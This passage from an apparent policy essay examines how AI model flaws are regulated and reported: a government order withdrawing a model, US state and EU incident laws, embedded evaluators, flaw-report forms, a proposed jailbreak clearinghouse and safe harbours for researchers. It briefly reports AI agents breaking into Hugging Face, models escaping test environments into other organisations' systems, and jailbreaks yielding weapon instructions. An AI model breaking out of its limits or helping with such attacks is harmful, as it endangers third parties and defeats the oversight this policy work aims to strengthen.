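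The government treated OpenAI differently. It first asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). On 8 July the government cleared a wider release, although UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours, according to *Policy Pulse*. Those jailbreaks sound more serious than Amazon's finding. OpenAI may have fixed them before the launch, or officials may have trusted it more because it had already restricted access. Without published criteria, other labs could not tell what would get a model withdrawn.

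### How the order differed from a recall

Anthropic called the order a recall, and it had a similar effect. The legal process was very different.

| | Car recall | Fable 5 order |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety | National security |
| Procedure | Usually an agreement; NHTSA can investigate and then order a recall | An order with immediate effect, followed by negotiation |
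| Evidence | A public report describes the defect, the risk and the vehicles | A letter without details, plus verbal evidence, according to Anthropic |
| Appeal | The manufacturer can argue its case before a final order and contest the order in court | Export-control law excludes most ordinary court review |
| What ends it | The manufacturer offers a free remedy and reports its progress | The government lifts the controls |

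Regulators have a good argument for acting first and discussing the evidence later. Millions of people can use a hosted model within days of its release, and NHTSA's investigations often take years. Aviation regulators also issue emergency orders without waiting for public comment, but an emergency airworthiness directive specifies the unsafe condition and how to correct it. Anthropic says the government's letter specified neither, so the company first had to work out what the government was worried about.

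Export controls are also poorly suited to this hazard, because they regulate who may receive a technology rather than whether it is safe. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, while Anthropic's foreign engineers could not have used the model to study it. The same powers would be an awkward way to deal with a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to people in distress.

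Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The executive order of 2 June 2026 instead called for a voluntary framework that would give the government up to 30 days' access before a release. It also told agencies to design a classified test for deciding which models the framework covers. Because the test is classified, a researcher who finds a flaw can't use it to argue that the government should act.

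### What state laws require after an incident

California's law on frontier models is already in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in almost the same words. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
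- A catastrophic risk causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

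A dangerous flaw that has not yet hurt anyone usually falls outside this list. xAI would not have had to report the chemical-weapon jailbreak under this definition, even if its engineers had confirmed every detail. A carmaker, by contrast, has to report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, whether or not anyone has been injured.

The agents' break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case. It killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in known damage, so only the fourth category could apply. Lawyers could argue over whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether the company had designed its cybersecurity test to provoke what they did.

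California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. All three require a warning within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. In the report, developers must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies and describe it briefly. They do not have to say how they will prevent a recurrence, and none of the three laws lets the state order a correction.

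Outsiders can file reports too. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal for developers and the public. But the state must review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public. The laws in New York and Illinois make the same distinction. Developers must also publish a way for people to contact them, but don't have to reply.

An outsider may have more success by showing that a lab broke its own promises. The California, New York and Illinois laws each require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a researcher showed that a lab had skipped a safeguard promised in its framework, the state's attorney general could sue. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue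 for a company at the $500 million threshold. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. A lab could also avoid violations by promising less, since it can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

New York's law may become stronger through new rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill was not specific enough, and that the amended version is close to California's law. But the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the labs, that can write rules. The office could require developers to report what they did after an incident, which would fill part of the gap in California's law.

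A large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in New York. The statement resembles the certificate that Volkswagen needed from the EPA, but it covers the developer's ownership and contact details, not the safety of its models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Latham & Watkins. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all the material reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published. The lab can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the lab's premises and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the lab can't make the fee depend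 on the result.

The auditor has to judge whether the lab followed the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, not whether its models are safe or a particular repair works. So a lab with a vague framework might pass easily. But the auditor also has to assess the lab's internal controls in detail, and might discover that nobody was reading the inbox for outside reports.

### What European law adds

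The EU's AI Act comes closer to a recall power. It requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Its voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, with the shortest for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that nobody has misused would not normally count as a serious incident here either.

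The European Commission can demand documents from an AI company, evaluate its model or appoint experts to do so, and ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how the Commission will use them. An independent researcher can't force the Commission to investigate, but could try to persuade the panel of scientific experts that can send it a formal alert about a model.

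Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and hardware to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, even if the product went on sale before that date. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available. They must also tell affected users how to protect themselves, which helps meet the third test of a genuine fix.

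A researcher's demonstration does not trigger these deadlines, which start only when the manufacturer has evidence of a real attack. According to *Policy Pulse*, the official reporting platform accepted only mandatory reports at launch, so researchers could not use it. The act's wider duties to handle vulnerabilities begin in December 2027.

Hosted models are mostly outside the Cyber Resilience Act because it covers products, not services. A chatbot that people use only through a website is generally a service. A coding tool installed on a computer is a product, and the act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs to work, which could include the hosted model behind the tool. Even then, the flaw has to be a cybersecurity weakness. A flaw that lets an instruction hidden in a document make the tool send a user's files to an attacker would probably qualify,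 but a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions probably would not.

| Law | What a company must report | Main deadline | Can an authority order a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes, backed by fines |
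| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | 24 hours for the first warning | From December 2027 |

### California's suit against OpenAI

Under the three state laws, only the attorney general can sue a lab for failing to report an incident. California also lets employees who handle safety risks sue if a lab punishes them for raising concerns. All three laws leave a lab's other legal duties in place, so ordinary lawsuits remain possible. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

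If the case depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen, earlier outside findings may matter. METR had documented dozens of incidents at the major AI companies, and such published evidence makes it harder to argue that nobody could have expected another. A court could also order changes to how a company works, which California's emergency office cannot do. But the state has yet to prove its allegations, and litigation is slow. In the St. Jude case, regulators rather than a judge brought about the correction to the transmitter, about four months after the company sued its critics.

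### Does liability discourage labs from keeping records?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits keeps labs quiet. They draw on legal scholars who warned in 2024 that this fear could discourage developers from documenting risks. Without a logged report, an injured person has to prove that the company should have known about the danger, which is harder than proving that it did know. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that nobody investigate an outsider's report or record how serious it is.

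Labs think about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill that would limit companies' liability for mass harm from frontier AI. Anthropic opposed the bill, and OpenAI backed away from it after a public backlash. The testimony shows that OpenAI wanted less exposure to lawsuits, but not that it or any other lab has ignored a flaw report because of liability concerns.

A lab gains little by keeping no record, because the reporter has one. A jury is likely to think worse of a company that received a detailed warning and did nothing than of one that investigated, disagreed about the severity and explained why. A prompt repair can help show that the company took care. American evidence rules also generally prevent an injured person from using a repair made after the injury to prove negligence, so a lab has less reason to fear that fixing a flaw will be treated as an admission of fault.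 But that rule doesn't protect the original report or the emails about it, which are what the scholars were worried about.

The reply works best for reports from outsiders who keep copies, and less well for a lab's own tests, which nobody else may know about. Congressional investigators used Boeing's internal records of its 2012 simulator test against the company, so a lawyer could conclude that Boeing should have written less down. The public would have been better off if Boeing had been required to send the result to the FAA.

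Legislators can weaken labs' incentive to avoid recording flaw reports by requiring every lab to keep these records. Carmakers must give NHTSA counts of complaints and warranty claims even if the numbers might help someone suing them. Removing liability altogether would be a poor solution, because labs would lose one of the few financial reasons to act on the reports they had recorded.

### Customers who want fewer safeguards

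A dissatisfied customer can switch to another chatbot in minutes, far more easily than an airline can replace its 737s. This gives labs a strong reason to fix flaws that hurt their users, such as an agent that deletes files or leaks company data. It gives them much less reason to fix jailbreaks, because the user wants the jailbreak to work and the victim may never have used the product.

Customers may even push a lab toward weaker protection. According to Anthropic, many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards blocked too much. The June 2026 repair made the model refuse more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also said that keeping users' data for 30 days, which helps it investigate jailbreaks, had put it at some disadvantage with customers. A lab that cared only about sales might have chosen differently in both cases.

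Large buyers could press an AI lab to fix a flaw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require outside audits when they buy AI systems, particularly for health and defence, and that they decide what insurers may exclude from cover. A hospital system or an insurer can ask for evidence that an ordinary subscriber would never see. But a government that depends on a lab's models may be reluctant to stop buying them.

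### Evaluators inside the labs

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared the six to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). Each will work within an agreed scope, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

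These arrangements are a large improvement on METR's six days at OpenAI that summer. Evaluators who stay for months can follow an incident from the first alarm to the repair, and could test the repair with prompts the lab has not seen. The table compares these evaluators with Illinois's future auditors and the NTSB.

| | Access | Publication and redaction | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Presumably either side, since no law requires it |
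| OpenAI's four evaluators | Whatever the agreed scope covers | They publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Presumably either side, since no law requires it |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | All material reasonably necessary, with security limits | The lab publishes a redacted report within 30 days and explains the redactions | The lab can change auditors but can't go without one |
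| NTSB | Legal power to obtain evidence | The NTSB publishes; the manufacturer can't edit the report | Only Congress |

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners leaves out that examiners work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave. An evaluator who depends on a lab's invitation may soften a criticism to keep that invitation, as METR acknowledged about some of its drafting decisions at OpenAI.

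Labs can also suspend voluntary access for good reasons. After its models escaped test environments in July 2026 and got into the systems of three organisations, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks. It wasn't simply avoiding scrutiny, since it paused its own cyber tests too, but outsiders lost access when they had the most reason to want it.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lowest level, which the group describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that. The group recommends that the leading labs move soon to the second level, where auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. It also wants auditors to disclose financial ties, observe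 a cooling-off period before moving to or from a lab, and work on standard terms so that labs can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Several of the group's members work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could benefit from more demand for audits, but these members also know the practical obstacles well.

The evaluators also have no one they can reliably take a finding to. If METR found that a repair at Anthropic did not work and the company disagreed, no American agency would have a clear duty to respond. Like METR, the NTSB can't order repairs, but the government has to answer its recommendations, and the FAA can ground the aircraft.

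## How should AI flaws be reported, and who protects the reporter?

METR's staff at Anthropic can at least raise a failed repair with the people who made it. Most people who find a flaw in an AI model have no such contacts. Suppose a graduate student finds a way to word questions that gets chatbots from three labs to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. She tries it 50 times on each chatbot, and it works 40 times on the first, 22 on the second and 5 on the third. She wants all three labs to fix the flaw, and she doesn't want to lose her accounts or be sued.

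The student first has to find the right form. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of developers, security organisations and incident databases. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, which catalogues attacks on AI, had 53. Three of the four developers' forms covered only vulnerabilities. Only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and there was little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors, so she would have to contact each lab separately.

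### One form for several labs

Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 authors for four changes to AI flaw reporting. Researchers would use a standard flaw report, labs would promise not to sue people who test in good faith, and bounties would cover safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected, including companies that build products on the models. It would also set a publication date and consider requests for more time.

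The standard report would name the system and give the time of the test, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it breaks. For a bad answer, it should also include how often the answer appears. From the student's counts of 40, 22 and 5 out of 50, the labs could see that the bad answer recurred and wasn't limited to one chatbot.

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and others released as a demonstration in July 2026, turns part of this proposal into working software. It begins with three yes-or-no questions. One is whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and accepts nothing further, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two questions sort the remaining reports into four types.

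| | Someone could exploit it on purpose | No likely malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| It has already caused harm | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| It has not yet caused harm | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The student's jailbreak is a vulnerability, so the form includes questions about possible attackers and leaves out those that apply only to other types of flaw. Six fields are required, and she can fill in up to 30. The core information is the system, the kind of flaw, a description, the likely impact, the time and an identifier for the reporter. Her contact details are optional.

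Developers wanted more detail than most existing forms collect. For example, people can use Claude through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product, and a flaw may appear in only one of these. FLARE-AI has room for such details, but it makes the steps to reproduce a flaw optional, whereas the 2025 proposal required them. Omitting these steps saves the reporter time but makes the report slower to check.

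FLARE-AI then suggests recipients based on the models and the type of flaw. For this jailbreak, it might suggest the three labs and CERT/CC, the centre that coordinates software vulnerabilities. An incident database would be a more natural choice if somebody had already been hurt. The software produces a machine-readable report, and the student decides who gets it. She can also download it without sending it to anyone.

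The paper describes automatic delivery to any of dozens of organisations. In the launch announcement, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write that reports reached only "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them, and they do not name any. For the rest, the student would get a list of recipients and a file that she would have to send to them herself. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the tool as feeding reports directly into CERT/CC's process, but the announcement does not confirm that CERT/CC was one of the organisations that had agreed to receive reports.

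Even a finished file would save her some work, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. It is less clear whether the file would get the flaw fixed sooner. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to improvements. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster handling of them.

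### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

The student can use a form to send the report, but three labs might still each rate its severity differently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would handle the case from start to finish.

1. Intake. The clearinghouse checks who the student is and accepts her report at any time of year. Some current bounties are open for only a month or two.
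2. Grading. Staff rate the jailbreak on one scale for all labs, and outside specialists check whether the chatbots' instructions are really dangerous.
3. Repair. All three labs and the relevant government bodies hear about it at the same time. They get a limited embargo, a period in which everyone keeps quiet while the labs work on a fix. The labs can share examples for training their filters.
4. Publication. When the embargo ends, the student can publish her work under her own name, and she receives a bounty that the participating labs fund. The clearinghouse publishes figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

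CERT/CC has long done much of this for ordinary software, including coordinating fixes among several companies. Because no company owns the finding, none can suppress it. CERT/CC has also begun to handle some AI vulnerabilities, and two people from CERT helped write the FLARE-AI paper. Expanding CERT/CC might be quicker than founding a new organisation.

But jailbreak reports would be harder to coordinate. An engineer can usually confirm a software flaw by running the program. Grading the student's finding requires knowing whether the instructions for growing the virus would work, and few people can judge that safely. The published result would also be less useful to the public. A software advisory can tell people to install an update, but users of a hosted chatbot have nothing to install and would mainly learn whether the lab had acted.

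If the labs fund the bounties, a lab that disliked its grades could threaten to leave and withdraw its money. Fixing contributions several years in advance would weaken that threat.

### Losing an account

The student may have broken three sets of rules before she reports anything. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited this kind of safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises a review that found none of seven top developers offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. More companies now promise some form of safe harbour, but those promises do not always cover jailbreaks.

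An account ban is a more likely punishment than a lawsuit. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers had lost their accounts at many companies, and that some also feared for their chances of getting a job there. If a lab closed the student's account, she could no longer check whether the lab's fix worked.

Labs have a good reason to close such accounts. Fifty requests for help with a virus look much the same whether they come from a student or a terrorist, and waiting to find out could be a terrible mistake. Labs could avoid some of these bans by registering researchers before they start testing. The clearinghouse's identity checks might work for this, but only if it did them before the testing and the labs accepted the results.

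Klyman and colleagues reported that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government made them. State governments do not seem about to do so. Ten state bills on frontier AI regulate developers, but none offers a safe harbour even for people who use AI in security research, according to Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026).

### The copyright exemption that officials refused

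US copyright law has an exemption for security research, but it fits the student's case badly. The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) requires the researcher to have lawfully acquired the device that runs the software, or to have permission from the owner or operator of the computer. Curry could meet the first condition by buying an Impreza, but the student can't buy the servers that run a chatbot, so she would need the lab's permission. The exemption also covers only security flaws, which leaves out research on problems such as biased answers.

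In 2024, researchers asked for a separate exemption to study harmful and undesirable output from generative AI. Opponents argued that the request was premature and its wording broad enough to cover Blu-ray players. The Register of Copyrights, who advises on exemptions, recommended refusing it. The final rule, published on govinfo, attributes the researchers' difficulties to companies' control over their own platforms rather than to the copyright provision, so an exemption would not have helped.

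The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the government on communications policy, disagreed. It thought some prompts might fall under the provision and believed academics who said the law was discouraging their work. It would have granted an exemption that did not require the system owner's permission.

The refusal still helped researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* cites passages in the Register's recommendation to show that three common methods do not by themselves violate the provision: using a jailbreak prompt, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around a limit on how fast someone can send requests. The centre's Hacking Policy Council had lobbied for this clarification, so the centre had reason to present the result as a win. But a lab that threatened the student under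 this provision would now have a weaker case.

The clarification doesn't protect her from other laws. Opening a new account after a ban could still break her contract with the lab, and a prosecutor or company might argue it was unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Justice Department's policy of not charging good-faith security researchers may not help either. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

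According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which met serious opposition. The existing security-research exemption therefore seems likely to be renewed. Supporters of new exemptions must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026. The renewed exemptions will take effect in October 2027, and any new ones probably will too.

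### HackerOne's safe harbour

A lab can give the student much of the protection that copyright officials declined to give. In January 2026 the bounty platform HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to make limited exceptions to its terms of service. The company also promises to support a researcher if someone else sues over authorised work, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026).

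HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* covers attempts to get past a model's safeguards, while a separate, older safe harbour covers conventional security research. It also states that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and that it cannot withdraw the protection afterwards. These limits matter because a lab embarrassed by a finding has a motive to call the finder reckless.

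The main limits are as follows.

- Each company has to choose it. HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but not the one for AI.
- It covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If the student found the flaw through a coding tool built on another lab's model, the toolmaker's promise would not bind the lab. She would need three promises to be safe from all three labs.
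- It does not change which flaws a programme accepts. A lab could promise not to sue her over a jailbreak and still have nobody assigned to read her report.
- It does not bind prosecutors, although written permission should make it harder to argue that her access was unauthorised.

The exceptions to the terms of service might also protect her account, but the published descriptions include no promise that a lab will restore an account its automatic systems have closed. A safe harbour needs that promise more for AI research than for car research, because Subaru could not have taken back the Impreza that Curry had bought.

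### Secrecy with and without an end date

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons. The student could apply to each, but if a lab accepted her, she would have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's terms forbid participants from revealing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent. The table compares these terms with the limited secrecy that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

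| | The two labs' biological bounties | Proposed embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Before a fix | Secret | Secret |
| After a fix | Still secret; Anthropic can consent to disclosure | The researcher can describe the work in general terms |
| If the lab never fixes it | Still secret | The same general description, once a reasonable period has passed |
| Harmful answers and full prompts | Secret | Still secret |
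| Warning another affected lab | Unclear | Allowed |
| Telling a government | No clear exception | Allowed |

Anthropic is less restrictive about the publication of other flaws. Under its policy for ordinary security vulnerabilities in its systems, quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them "only to coordinate on the timing". Anthropic also allows publication of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. For serious flaws it finds in other organisations' software, it will soon adopt a default of publishing after 30 days.

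The argument for treating biological jailbreaks differently is that a criminal could use a published method before the labs had blocked it. This is a good reason for secrecy before a fix, and for some secrecy afterwards. The student's wording works on three chatbots, so it would remain dangerous until all three labs had blocked it. Even then, someone might adapt it to get past the new filters. The chatbots' instructions for growing the virus would be dangerous no matter how many filters the labs built.

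None of this justifies hiding that a lab received a serious report in March and fixed the flaw in July. Criminals would learn very little from those dates, since it is already well known that people can jailbreak frontier models. OpenAI has described UK AISI's search for biological jailbreaks in general terms, including the number of detailed reports. If a lab can safely publish that much about testing it arranged, an outside researcher should be able to publish as much about a flaw the lab has fixed.

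Secrecy can also leave people in danger. If the student signed the first lab's agreement, she might be unable to warn the other two. The labs could warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that has arranged for members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to share such information. But outsiders don't know how much the labs share, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish figures on it.

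A lab could more convincingly defend confidentiality as a fair condition for payment in a voluntary bounty if the student had another safe way to report a biological jailbreak. Some people will refuse to sign, as one Hacker News commenter did about OpenAI's biological bounty, writing that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". One comment doesn't show how many skilled researchers stay away. Still, Anthropic itself has warned that a malicious researcher without a legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak might sell it on a black market.

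### Too many reports

A form that makes reporting easy for the student also makes it easy for many people to report the same flaw. If 500 people found slightly different versions of her jailbreak and each sent a report to 12 organisations, the recipients would get 6,000 reports about one weakness. Security researchers raised this problem during FLARE-AI's development and suggested software that could recognise similar reports. Longpre and colleagues do not list such software among the main changes they made in response to feedback.

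The best answer to this objection is the clearinghouse's grading, because its staff could combine the 500 reports and send each lab a single report. The frequency count in the 2025 report format would also help them discard one-off mistakes. FLARE-AI's three opening questions would not help much, since they sort reports by type, not quality. An AI model could also fill in all 30 fields with convincing nonsense.

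The clearinghouse would still need enough staff to read all 500 reports. The low fix rates for bulk reports in open-source software suggest that FLARE-AI was right to start with organisations that had agreed to receive its reports.

### Keeping dangerous details from leaking

Every additional recipient could leak the student's method. FLARE-AI reduces the risk by not storing reports centrally unless the reporter chooses otherwise, and it is designed to give incident databases less technical detail than it gives developers. But it sends some reports by email and cannot control what happens to them afterwards. Under OpenAI's more cautious plan for software flaws found with AI, the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). That approach would be harder to use for a jailbreak that affects three competitors, because the first lab to receive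 the report might not tell the others.

The clearinghouse would be an obvious target for spies and criminals because it would hold working jailbreaks for many models in one place, and perhaps shared collections of them for training filters. An embargo prevents authorised people from publishing too early, but it would not stop a break-in. Strong security would help, and so would deleting the chatbots' dangerous answers once the specialists had graded them. But the present arrangement is not obviously safer, since a researcher with nowhere to report may keep the same material on a laptop or post it online.

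### What counts as a flaw

All three labs would probably agree that a chatbot should not help someone grow a dangerous virus, but they might disagree about whether it should flatter its users or give a one-sided account of an election. FLARE-AI accepts reports of all these problems. It defines a flaw as something that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy, so a reporter can rely on a rule that the lab never wrote down. The form shows the policies that apply to the product the reporter chooses. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their categories reflect views about acceptable behaviour that other people may dispute.

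The clearinghouse avoids much of this argument by handling only jailbreaks. Its common scale should also reduce disputes about severity, especially if an independent expert can hear appeals. Such a scale may be coming, since in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). However, a scale for jailbreaks can't settle whether flattery is a flaw. Transluce deals with this by treating most behavioural flaws separately from security vulnerabilities. A coordinator could do the same and send reports of flattery straight to the public databases, where customers can judge for themselves.

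### A coordinator that can't order a repair

None of these proposals would let the coordinator force a lab to fix anything. CERT/CC can't force a fix either, but it can publish an advisory if a company does nothing. A clearinghouse could announce only that a named lab had left a serious jailbreak open for 90 days, because publishing the student's prompt would not be safe.

That announcement might still have some effect, because customers and the government bodies that had received the report at the start of the embargo could ask the lab about it. With figures on repair times, people could also see whether one lab was consistently slower than its competitors, which a single researcher could never establish. A lab that cared little about its reputation could ignore all this unless a law required it to act. FLARE-AI puts even less pressure on labs, because it delivers a report and leaves the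 reporter to follow it up.

The repair times would also need checking. If the clearinghouse relied on each lab to announce when it had fixed a jailbreak, a lab could shorten its recorded times by announcing early. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not make anyone responsible for retesting the repair. The clearinghouse could ask the student to do it, using wording the labs had not seen, if she still had her accounts.
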